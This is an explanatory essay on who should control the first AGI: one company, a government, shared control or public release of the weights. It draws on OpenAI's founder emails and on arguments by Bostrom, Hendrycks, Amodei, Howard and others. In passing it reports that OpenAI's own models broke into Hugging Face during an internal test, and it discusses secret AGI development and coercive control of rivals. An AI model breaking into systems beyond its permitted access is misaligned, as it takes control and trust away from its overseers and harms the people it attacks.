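# Who should hold the first AGI: one party or everyone, and whether leaking its weights could be right

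## What the choice is, and how it first arose at OpenAI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, set out in 2015 to build it first, and it has rivals with the same aim. If one of them succeeds, somebody will have to decide who may use the system, on what terms, and who may hold a copy. Some writers would leave it with a small, careful group, others would divide control among many parties, and others would give it to everyone. People also disagree about whether employees who think their company has chosen wrongly could be right to overrule it by leaking the system.

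The definition comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. A system that writes better software than any programmer but negotiates less well than the best negotiators does not meet it. The definition concerns only performance, not whether the system is conscious or what goals it has.

### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it.

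A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Customers send it requests and receive answers, and the developer decides who may use it and for what, and can monitor that use. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently found accounts using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported them. It could do this partly because all the traffic ran through its own system. With open weights, which the developer publishes for anyone to download, people run the model on their own hardware and the developer cannot see how they use it. ("Open source" properly refers to the program code, which a developer may or may not publish alongside the weights.) Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a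 helper, and that some companies control your dealings with the helper while others let you take it home.

Weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Once strangers have downloaded it, the developer can delete its own posting and offer a better version, but it cannot delete their copies, and they can pass the file to people the developer does not know about. A court could order the holders it knows about to erase their copies, but it could not do this for holders it cannot identify.

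A developer that keeps its model's weights this year can still publish them next year, but once it publishes them it can't take them back. This favors waiting, but less than it seems to, because a developer that alone controls an AGI might use the time to make its own position permanent, and keeping the weights would then be hard to reverse too.

Even if an AGI's weights were published, governments and rich companies could run it well before most households could, because very large models need many expensive chips.

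### A laboratory that believes it has AGI

Suppose a laboratory finishes training a new model in the spring. Its researchers spend some weeks trying it on every kind of task they can think of, and they come to believe, perhaps wrongly, that it is an AGI. The chief executive, the security staff and two or three research teams know about this. Customers are still using last year's model, and the public has heard nothing.

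In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists internally. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would wait longer, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder and the authorities shutting them down. Meanwhile, they would use the system for AI research to build stronger ones. A few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials from the US executive branch would decide which of those people's warnings to take seriously.

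Kokotajlo argues that even company leaders with bad motives would tell the president about the project, because they would want the president on their side. A president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already shared the secret would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. All this is one person's forecast, and he says he is not confident in it. The project could not stay secret, for instance, if training an AGI required something hard to hide, such as constant learning from millions of customers.

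The laboratory's leaders have four broad options:

- They can keep the system. The company then decides alone how to use it and how much of its ability to sell, and to whom. It could do this openly, since announcing an AGI and holding on to the weights are compatible.
- They can hand it to a government, which becomes the single holder in the company's place.
- They can share control: the weights stay locked up, and decisions about training, use and release need the agreement of several parties, who might be outside directors, other companies, states or an international body.
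- They can publish the weights.

A laboratory might go through several of these options in turn, though publication has to come last. For example, it might keep the system for a year and then accept outside control.

A laboratory can be open about an AI system in several ways, though people often argue about "openness" as if it were one thing, and Kokotajlo admits that he used to. The laboratory can disclose that the system exists. It can also disclose what the system can do and how risky its own staff think it is, by publishing test results and a safety case, which is the written argument that the system will not cause a disaster. It can do both without releasing the weights. Kokotajlo now wants a good deal of both kinds of disclosure, but he wants the weights withheld, which would keep them from terrorists. The public would know what the newest systems can do and could criticise the people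 in charge. At least ten thousand outside researchers would study the models through a monitored connection, and employees could comment publicly on the safety case without the company's approval.

People who learn that an AGI exists can object, legislate or prepare, but they can't run it. Telling them also informs rivals and hostile states. Kokotajlo thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this drawback. By then, he argues, the main foreign adversaries will probably have found out by spying. Someone who has the research methods can't run the finished system either, but may be able to build another one.

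Who makes the disclosure also matters. The developer's leadership has legal authority over the weights, can take advice, and answers to a board and to the courts. Publishing the weights may be foolish, but the leadership has the right to decide. An employee with access to the weights lacks that authority, has probably promised confidentiality, and knows only some of the relevant facts. She may also be the only person who both knows of a danger and is willing to talk about it. Releasing the weights without permission would be a leak, but she could instead act as a whistleblower by telling a regulator or a newspaper that the system is dangerous, without releasing the weights.

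Someone who discovered AGI alone, outside any organisation, would break no promise to an employer by publishing it. He would also have no colleagues to tell him if he had misjudged it. Such a person is unlikely to exist, because OpenAI's founders had concluded by early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. The case is still useful for ethics because it removes questions of contract and loyalty, leaving only the question of what anyone who had an AGI ought to do with it.

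### How OpenAI's founders met the question

OpenAI's founders discussed most of these options by email, years before they had a system worth keeping secret. Their messages are public because one founder, Elon Musk, later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over its change from a nonprofit into a business. The 2015 and 2016 emails quoted here come from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released through the lawsuit and the company's own posts. The 2017 emails come from *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post in which OpenAI (2024) printed them with its own commentary. OpenAI was the defendant and chose what to print, which is a reason to trust the emails more than the commentary. None of the quoted messages defines AGI.

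In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. In June he proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and said seemed safest. In the same email he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide what was good for the world when that was not obvious: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Neither man mentioned the tension between spreading power widely and leaving these decisions to five people.

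That November Altman added a rule requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The rule would be in the bylaws, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to it, so an employee who disagreed with the board would have known from her first day that the decision was the board's.

In public the founders stressed distribution. Musk held that the best defence against dangerous AI was to put AI in as many hands as possible. His December 2015 draft of the launch announcement committed OpenAI to spreading the technology "as broadly as possible", so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". In March 2016 a fact-checker from the magazine *Wired* asked whether OpenAI really saw this as humanity's best chance against a malicious AI in private hands. Greg Brockman, another founder, answered that many agents with about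 the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check", and added that he would not claim to have all the answers. Musk approved the wording. The argument depends on capabilities being roughly equal, as Brockman said, but also on defenders being able to stop an attack in time, which he did not mention.

By then the founders had already met an objection in private. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from a correspondent whose name is redacted in the published copy. The writer warned that open-sourcing AI would not automatically solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and pointed to an essay on the blog *Slate Star Codex*. Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led OpenAI's research, replied within the hour and explained the essay's argument. It concerned a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities increase very fast once it reaches a certain level. If that happens,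 and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind, and nobody has time to respond.

Sutskever wrote that as the company came closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing was still right for the time being, but the reason he gave was recruitment. Musk agreed, replying only "Yup".

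OpenAI has since cited this exchange as proof that Musk knew the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". A one-word reply sent five minutes after a dense paragraph is weak evidence that Musk had thought the point through and agreed, but Sutskever had stated it plainly and Musk did not object. The phrase about the fruits raises a harder problem, because people can receive the benefits of a system, such as cheap medicine, and still have no say over it. If everyone is to get the fruits but only a few are to hold the system, those few decide what counts as a fruit and who gets it, and Sutskever did not say in his email who they should be.

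The founders quarrelled over this in 2017 because of money. In July Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion, and he wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". The same month Musk sent round an article on China's plans for AI and commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied with a sequence for OpenAI: a research nonprofit until the end of the year, a company from 2018, and after that "Government project (when: ??)". When the founders negotiated over the company, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and absolute control, according to OpenAI. His own email of 13 September set out milder terms. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would "change quickly" as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members, and he would end up with about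 a quarter of the influence.

Sutskever and Brockman did not believe that Musk's control would fade. On 20 September they told him, in an email headed "Honest Thoughts", that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive while telling them he hated being one, and they concluded that control mattered a great deal to him. He had argued that their power to leave would protect them. They answered that once the company was truly on its way to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, so resigning would not restrain anyone. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They therefore wrote that it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator if you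 chose to" when other structures would avoid that possibility. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him why the title of chief executive was so important to him.

Their case against Musk was that nobody would be able to stop him if he changed his mind, and it did not depend on his being a bad man. They wanted the company governed differently, and neither suggested publishing the system so that no one could monopolise it. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over, and he resigned as co-chair the following February.

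In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had brought his claims about OpenAI's nonprofit mission too late, and the judge agreed, so nobody ruled on their merits (Fortune, 2026). Musk has said he will appeal. Competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open when Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reviewed the case after August.

### The position in late 2026

The strongest models are now closed, developers reserve some of them for selected users, and open models trail by months. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind publish the weights of some models but keep their best ones private. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its most powerful model, Kimi K3. According to CBS News, Moonshot says K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some of the leading closed models at certain jobs, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. If one of the leading American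 companies trained an AGI and kept it private, as these companies now do with their best models, it would start as the only holder without anyone having to argue that it should.

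## The case for keeping the first AGI in a few hands

People who want to keep the first AGI from the public may be claiming only that nobody should publish the weights, or that one company, government or small group should control the system and decide what happens next. Someone who accepts the first claim can still want a dozen parties to share control of the secured weights, and some of the best-known opponents of publication do want power divided. The arguments for keeping the system from the public support the first claim better than the second.

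### Waiting keeps the choice open

Nobody can take back published weights. In a footnote to *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote that if it is easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, starting out open has a disadvantage, because the developer loses the chance to choose later.

Some invented numbers show how much that chance can be worth. Suppose the laboratory thinks publishing has a 70 percent chance of doing good, worth 10 on some scale, and a 30 percent chance of doing harm, worth minus 20. Publishing today then has an expected value of 1 (7 minus 6). If a year of testing would show whether publishing would do good or harm, the laboratory could wait and publish only if it would do good. Waiting would then have an expected value of 7, minus any value lost to the delay.

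Waiting is worth that much only if the laboratory learns something during the year. It may not, since testers can't find out what every criminal in the world would do with the system. The laboratory also has to publish if the results are good. If there is only a one in ten chance that it would, waiting is worth 0.7, which is less than publishing at once. After a year's sole use of the most capable system in the world, the laboratory would have selfish reasons to call the tests inconclusive. Bostrom pointed out that a developer that is open now but free to close later has made no credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI. The commitment is even weaker if the developer starts out closed and is merely free to open later.

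Delaying publication probably does less harm than it seems to, because a company can sell or give away an AGI's services without publishing the weights. So a reader might accept all these objections and still oppose publication, but would want somebody outside the laboratory to decide when the delay should end.

### A lead gives time for safety work

Bostrom's main argument concerns the gap between the leading developer and its rivals, which openness would narrow. By "openness" he meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Publishing an AGI's weights would probably narrow the gap further, because rivals could use the finished system for their own research.

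If AI developers all share their algorithms and code, they differ only in data and computing power, so more of them end up close to the front. The leading developer still has to solve what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend. Part of the solution may depend on the details of the finished system, in which case nobody can build or test that part beforehand. Bostrom supposes that this work takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can do it and still be first, but one with a two-month lead could finish it only by letting someone else go first, who may be less careful.

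The number of rivals matters too. If each had a one in ten chance of going ahead without safeguards, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 19 percent with two rivals and 88 percent with twenty. (These figures are an illustration, not Bostrom's.)

Some safety measures reduce a system's performance rather than delay its release. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far enough ahead could use the slower AI until researchers found a safety method that slowed it less, but a developer with rivals close behind would lose its lead.

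AI companies currently have only short leads over one another. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). These companies already keep their best models closed, so closed weights alone have not given any of them the six months in Bostrom's example.

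Amodei proposes other ways to gain time. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead over China, giving companies time to develop their models more carefully. He also wants a law requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The shorter wait is roughly what Bostrom's argument implies for a company with rivals close behind, though Amodei may have had other reasons for it.

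However, the most careful developer won't necessarily be in the lead, and secrecy tends to favour the largest, such as a giant company or a state, whether or not it is careful. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building AI takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. In *y* years, a lone researcher has a chance *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding a given idea and *p*^*k* of finding them all. A closed group of *n* researchers has a chance *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) of finding a given idea and *q*^*k* of finding them all, so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. If *ry* is 0.1, a group of ten is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed when one idea is needed, and about 290 times as likely when three are needed. If everyone instead publishes ideas as they find them, and the winner is whoever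 adds the last one, a group's chances rise only in rough proportion to its size.

The leader may also spend its time on something other than safety. Kokotajlo expects the first holders of an AGI to use it to build stronger systems. Anthropic's delay is modest evidence that a leader would work on safety instead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. But smaller-scale internal research continues, and Amodei says only a law can ensure that companies in general comply.

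Another objection Bostrom raises to his own argument is that secrecy keeps out people who could make the system safer. It also keeps out people who could make the system more powerful, but he thinks safety may suffer more. Developers find out fairly soon if their system is less capable than they believed, but they can deceive themselves about its safety for much longer, and outsiders are better placed to correct them. Outsiders may also care more about the public good than employees do. Bostrom allows that an exceptionally conscientious group might do better alone, but adds that most groups will think they are exceptionally conscientious whether or not they are.

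Outside researchers need some access to a system in order to study it, but they don't need to own a copy. Bostrom's own recommendations follow this line:

- He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not give away too much else.
- He generally welcomes openness about a project's values, goals and governance. It helps the projects that many people would like to see win, and rivals who expect to gain from another project's success have less reason to cut corners. Developers could strengthen this by holding shares in one another.
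- He is less sure about capabilities. If people know what AI can do, they can prepare for it and governments can step in. But he cites a simple model in which developers who know more about one another's capabilities race harder.
- Openness about code and science costs little while advanced AI is far off, because the information will have spread by the end anyway. It becomes dangerous in the final stage, when it could take away a leader's chance to slow down.

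The verdict on code and science also depends on how much weight future generations get. Someone who weighs their lives equally with those of people now alive will care most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or comparable permanent ruin, and will accept a few years' delay to reduce it. Bostrom judges a closer race to be bad on balance from that point of view. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to hurry, since almost 1 percent of them die each year and a superintelligent AI might greatly lengthen the lives of those still alive when it arrives.

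Such a person also has more reason to favor a close race, because it makes it more likely that many people will share the benefits. For any individual, going from nothing to a small share of an immensely rich future matters far more than going from a small share to a large one. Bostrom says only that it is "more plausible" on this view that a close race is good. People now alive should still not accept much extra risk for the sake of speed, because a catastrophe would kill them too and Bostrom expects more openness to speed up AI only modestly.

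### One leader could stop worse systems

A developer with a long lead might be able to make its own system safe and also prevent anyone else from launching a worse one. Bostrom calls the arrangement that would make this possible a "singleton", a world order in which one coordinated agency makes the decisions at the highest level. A singleton could be a world government that answered to everyone or a worldwide dictatorship.

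Bostrom favours, or at least takes seriously, keeping the first AGI in a few hands, because some future technology may favour attack over defence. For example, it might become cheap to engineer an organism that devastates the natural environment, while protection stays prohibitively expensive. If many independent actors had the technology, one of them would eventually release the organism by accident, for blackmail, in war or out of a wish to destroy. Biology may not turn out this way, but Bostrom worries that some technology will, perhaps one that only superintelligent AIs would invent. A world that can't coordinate would then have no way to prevent the disaster. A few actors can reach agreement more easily than many, so it may help if only a few have advanced AI at the start. He suggests that a frontrunner with enough of a lead could achieve global coordination and then permanently block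 AI that was more efficient but less desirable.

He has a similar worry about digital minds, meaning AIs whose own welfare might matter. Independent owners would keep copying their digital workers until a new copy working as hard as it could earned no more than it cost to run. If one country passed laws to protect these workers, the owners could move production to another.

The usual alternative is a balance between many AIs, which Musk and other founders of OpenAI hoped for in its early days. Bostrom doubts that a balance would protect people. He points out that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once shared the planet with them. Several AIs built from the same code might also share the same flaw. This concern is stronger for published weights, because every copy of a published AGI would be identical at first.

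But "global coordination" would involve coercion, since some states might agree to stop their own projects but the leader would have to force the others. Bostrom distinguishes the singleton from the capture of the future by a small group, and says one can want the first and oppose the second. The distinction is sound, but while a laboratory had the power to stop every other project on earth, it would also have the power to capture the future, and everyone else would depend on its willingness to hand that power over.

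In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that rival states would not let the leader gain a monopoly on superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the United States started a proposed "Manhattan Project" to build it, they write, China could see the site by satellite and would have reason to attack, because the Americans might either succeed and dominate China or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They expect rivals to begin with spying and covert sabotage and, if that failed, to consider striking the data centres. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

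They also think the contest would make governments reckless. Officials who believe second place means defeat might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of the AI. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

This forecast of how governments would behave assumes that rivals would notice the project in time and be able to stop it. If the forecast is right, a state that tries to gain a monopoly may start a war before it can prevent anything. If it is wrong, the leader gets its monopoly, and the outcome depends on how the leader uses it.

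### How far today's advocates go

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a monopoly but firmly oppose publishing the most dangerous weights. They want an international agreement that forbids the release of models above certain levels of ability, such as any model as good as an expert virologist. They think publishing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a bioweapon. They want companies to guard against employees who might release weights because they believe technology should be freely accessible. But they do not ask companies to secure their weights against the most capable states, since that could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. If their plan worked, it would keep very capable AI from terrorists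 while leaving it in the hands of several great powers.

The rule proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues would forbid anyone to publish an AGI, because an AGI is by definition as good as the best virologists. A developer could perhaps remove the system's knowledge of viruses and publish the rest, but the result would no longer be an AGI. The rule depends on attackers having the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that technology which favours defenders should spread widely, and they accept that frequently updated software can hold up well against attack.

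Amodei's position is milder. The release of Kimi K3 had alarmed the American industry, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. In response, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July defending open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei answered that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

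His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he says open weights have no bearing on this, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for China's army. His lesser but still serious worries are cyberattacks, biological attacks and AI systems with goals of their own. He thinks open weights may be riskier here, because developers can't easily add safeguards to them or monitor their use, and can't withdraw them. But he argues that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would not help, because legitimate American companies are not the ones likely to misuse them.

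He instead wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. He also wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release, in China as well as the United States. He would use the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can make them safer. He does not accept the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. In November he went further and asked for the government to have the power to block a model's training or use if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

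These tests would apply equally to open and closed models. A company that keeps the weights of a dangerous AGI may pass by adding filters and monitoring, but the same system with open weights would probably fail because users could remove those safeguards. In practice, Amodei's policy would probably leave an AGI with its developer, subject to the government's permission, even though he rejects a ban.

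Amodei's critics point out that Anthropic would gain from this. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that closed laboratories stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models, and that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of rules that entrench the largest companies in the name of safety. Amodei says he has never aimed to protect American companies from competition. His interest in the outcome is a good reason to have someone independent run the tests, though it does not make him wrong about biology.

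Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, objects to Anthropic's reasoning about China. Anthropic sells its models for American government and defence work, so its complaint is that the wrong state would have the capability. The firm says this may be sound American policy but is not an argument about safety. It also notes that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved no open weights. OpenAI's own models carried it out during an internal test, which shows that a developer can keep a model's weights private and still fail to control what the model does.

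Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in AI, makes a more general argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He uses AGI to mean a system as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, a slightly lower bar than matching the best humans. He asks whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and writes that anyone who finds the answer obvious should think twice about publishing the algorithms and weights of an AGI.

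The answer is less obvious than he implies, because the US National Institutes of Health already makes the genome of the smallpox virus available to anyone. The agency may be wrong to do so, but its decision shows that not all experts think such information should be hidden. People who would withhold an AGI's weights therefore have to explain why the weights are more dangerous than the smallpox genome. One explanation is that a genome is only a description, and turning it into a virus takes skilled people, equipment and materials. An AGI could supply much of the skill, as a team of virologists would, but not the equipment or materials, which governments could still control.

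Bengio objects to publishing the weights of systems at or above human level, but not to open weights in general, and he wants elected governments, not chief executives, to decide where to draw the line. He thought in 2024 that publishing the models of the time probably did more good than harm to safety. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says that his own group uses open models and that they have a good political effect by sharing power. He also writes that no single person, company or government should be able to abuse the power of AGI, so he would not leave the laboratory in sole charge of the weights he wants it to withhold.

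## The case for giving the weights to everyone

Some people share Bengio's fear of a single holder but, unlike him, would make the most powerful models public. They argue that secrecy won't keep weights from dangerous people, that a few executives have no right to control such a system, and that everyone has a claim to something built from everyone's writings. Most of them were writing about the models of their day, so their arguments may not apply to the first AGI.

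### Restriction may favour the rich and the dishonest

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, attacked a proposal to license the developers of the most capable models. Because such models are general-purpose tools, he argues, nobody can guarantee that one will never help a blackmailer, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.

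People who have the model itself can do much more. They can retrain it for new purposes, study how it works inside and use it to build better models, so their advantage grows. If AI becomes extremely powerful, Howard expects everyone who cares about money or power to seek this kind of access. Governments and large companies could train their own models, which cost about $100 million in 2023, and criminals could steal one. Ambitious people could seek jobs at the companies that hold the models, or at the licensing agency, which might become the most powerful body in the world. Everyone else would have only the restricted service.

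Howard writes that large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies, and that the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state. George Hotz, founder of the self-driving software company comma.ai, has a similar fear. According to AI Productivity's *George Hotz Argues Closed-Source AI Creates a New Feudal Class System*, he calls closed AI "neofeudalism" because a few laboratories decide how everyone else will depend on them.

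Howard's alternative draws on the Enlightenment. Most societies once reserved education and power for an elite, and he argues that they turned out better when they stopped. He says most people are not criminals and would use AI to create things and protect one another. He would leave the models unrestricted and have the law deal with dangerous uses by making people liable for the harm they do and securing sensitive equipment, such as machines that print DNA.

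Theft would make restriction imperfect, but an imperfect restriction can still be worth having. Suppose that thirty governments, companies and gangs got hold of a restricted AGI. Publishing its weights would also give it to every small group with a grudge and enough computers to run it. More defenders would get it too, and the question of whether they would gain as much as attackers comes later.

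Howard hoped that gamers around the world might pool their machines to train models, but *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. If training the first AGI costs billions of dollars, far fewer organisations could build their own than he supposed. Restricting access to the weights would then keep AGI from a larger number of dangerous people than he expected, but it would also concentrate power more than he feared.

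Howard's plan to regulate uses has a gap, because liability only deters people who fear the courts. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, in *The OpenAI Shock*, compares enthusiasts for open weights to early pilots who loved flying without air-traffic control. Air-traffic control is the kind of rule Howard wants, since it governs how people fly but lets them keep their aeroplanes. But nobody can watch what a stranger does with a downloaded model in the way that controllers can watch aeroplanes.

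Some arrangements would give people more access than a chat window but less than a personal copy. In Kokotajlo's proposal, outside researchers would study an AGI through a monitored connection, which would let them do far more than an ordinary customer can. But the company could still cut them off, so this would not remove the dependence that Howard and Hotz object to.

### The laboratories as the source of danger

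Salvatore Sanfilippo, an Italian programmer who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, replied to Amodei in July 2026. He believes AI may soon become very dangerous and could even cause human extinction, but he considers open models the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff are testing a new model or when someone with early access does something wrong. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such a test.

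He adds that a single insider with the wrong goals could leak a closed model, with the same result as if the company had published it. Leaks worry him more than releases because companies test open models before publishing them, and by then customers have used similar models for some time.

A new model is at first most dangerous inside the laboratory, because it exists nowhere else. Publishing it wouldn't remove this danger, since the staff would still have to test it first. The risk of a leak is a reason for the company to guard the weights better rather than publish them. If the chance of a leak this year is one in five, keeping the weights private still gives a four in five chance of avoiding, for that year, whatever harm publication would do.

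The reassuring facts about open models also don't apply to the first AGI. Customers can't have already used something similar, because it is the first. Antirez suggests that developers could train open models without certain branches of science, but a model with such gaps would not be an AGI. One of his two greatest fears is that a few individuals will cause a catastrophe with a virus, and publishing an AGI would let more people try.

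His final argument is that the chief executives of AI companies have no right to make hard choices for humanity, because nobody selected them and they are only in this position because they happen to have money and chips. This is a good objection to a company keeping an AGI to itself, but it also applies to publishing the weights. A chief executive who releases them has decided for everyone alive that they will live with whatever strangers do with the weights, and no later government can reverse that decision.

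Publishing the system would still differ from keeping it, because the executive would give up most of the power to make decisions for other people every day. But on this argument, no chief executive has the legitimacy to decide to publish it either. Antirez says no company should judge alone whether its model is safe enough, and he wants a joint safety organisation with experts from all over the world. He does not ask companies to publish their most powerful systems. He also warns that people may die if slowing AI down delays new medicines.

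### Whether the secret would keep

Ben Goertzel, one of the people behind the open-source AGI project OpenCog, had called with colleagues for transparent AI development. Some people objected that this would put AGI in the wrong hands. Goertzel replied in *Transparent AGI* (2016) that if AGI takes years of gradual work, it is "bound to leak out" of any company, because employees come and go. He doubted that a secret government laboratory would do better, because there are so many spies. But he accepted that if AGI depended on a fairly simple trick, there would be a reasonable argument for keeping it secret, provided one trusted the people who knew it.

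Goertzel's argument is stronger for research methods than for weights, because an employee who changes jobs can remember a method but not billions of numbers. Open models trail closed ones by only months, which suggests that methods do spread quickly. But if rivals will soon build their own AGI, the first holder's monopoly will end even if nobody publishes anything, so there is less reason to take the risk of publishing. The case for publishing is stronger if the holder could use its AGI to get permanently ahead in those few months.

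Goertzel mainly argues that openness affects what people build. He expects a large and varied community with no single commercial aim to notice risks that a company overlooks and to produce a more robust and beneficial AGI. He admits an open AGI would be easier for malicious people to obtain, but he thinks a closed project is more likely to go wrong through the mistakes of well-meaning people, and especially through the narrow aims of a company or an army. A closed AGI might also provoke attacks or an arms race, because outsiders would resent it. He says he has no simple, knockout argument for openness.

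This argument supports opening the research early. A laboratory that has finished its AGI in secret can't go back and give it years of outside criticism. Outsiders could still find faults after publication and repair their own copies, but they couldn't make anyone else install the repair. Goertzel concedes that any particular AGI might be safer with a chosen group, depending on how good the group is, how many dangerous people there are and how much computing power the system needs.

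### Whether people own what they helped to make

A company that trains an AGI draws on a large part of what people have written and on generations of public science. Some people conclude that the AGI belongs at least partly to humanity, and some of them also say that companies should have to release the weights. They compare the companies to the English landowners who fenced off common land.

The first inference has some force. A novelist who learns from other people's books owes their authors only the price of the books, but she does not process millions of them to make a machine that can replace their authors. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay the publisher Bloomsbury a multimillion-dollar settlement in a lawsuit over training on pirated works. A debt to humanity in general would be harder to calculate than a debt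 to one publisher. Still, it would be strange if the developer were entitled to everything when everyone else contributed too.

However, a claim to a share of the benefits does not by itself give anyone a claim to the weights. Owning something can mean receiving the income from it, having a say in how it is run, or possessing it, and people often have one of these rights without the others. If the citizens of a country jointly own a dam, each can expect cheap electricity and a vote on who manages it, but none may open the gates alone. If humanity jointly owns an AGI, a developer that publishes the weights gives away something it only partly owns. Many of the other owners would object, probably including some of the writers whose work went into it.

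The claim to the weights is stronger if the holder can't be trusted to share. A promise of benefits is worth little when the holder controls the most capable system in the world and can stop sharing. Someone with her own copy, and the computers to run it, doesn't need the promise. But there are other ways to secure a share, such as taxes, stock or board seats, at least while courts can enforce them. Altman has proposed that the government take 5 percent of OpenAI, which Mallaby opposes. That stake would leave out a Brazilian novelist whose books helped train the system. Her complaint would be fair, but giving her a share too could resolve it.

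### What the technology industry asked for

Microsoft published the July 2026 letter that Amodei answered. It first appeared with 25 signatories, including IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX joined later, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

Their reasons are mostly economic. With open weights, a hospital or a new company can build on an advanced model without training its own or paying a leading laboratory's prices for every task. Competition lowers prices and spreads the gains. Customers can control their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories point out that most of the internet already runs on open-source software.

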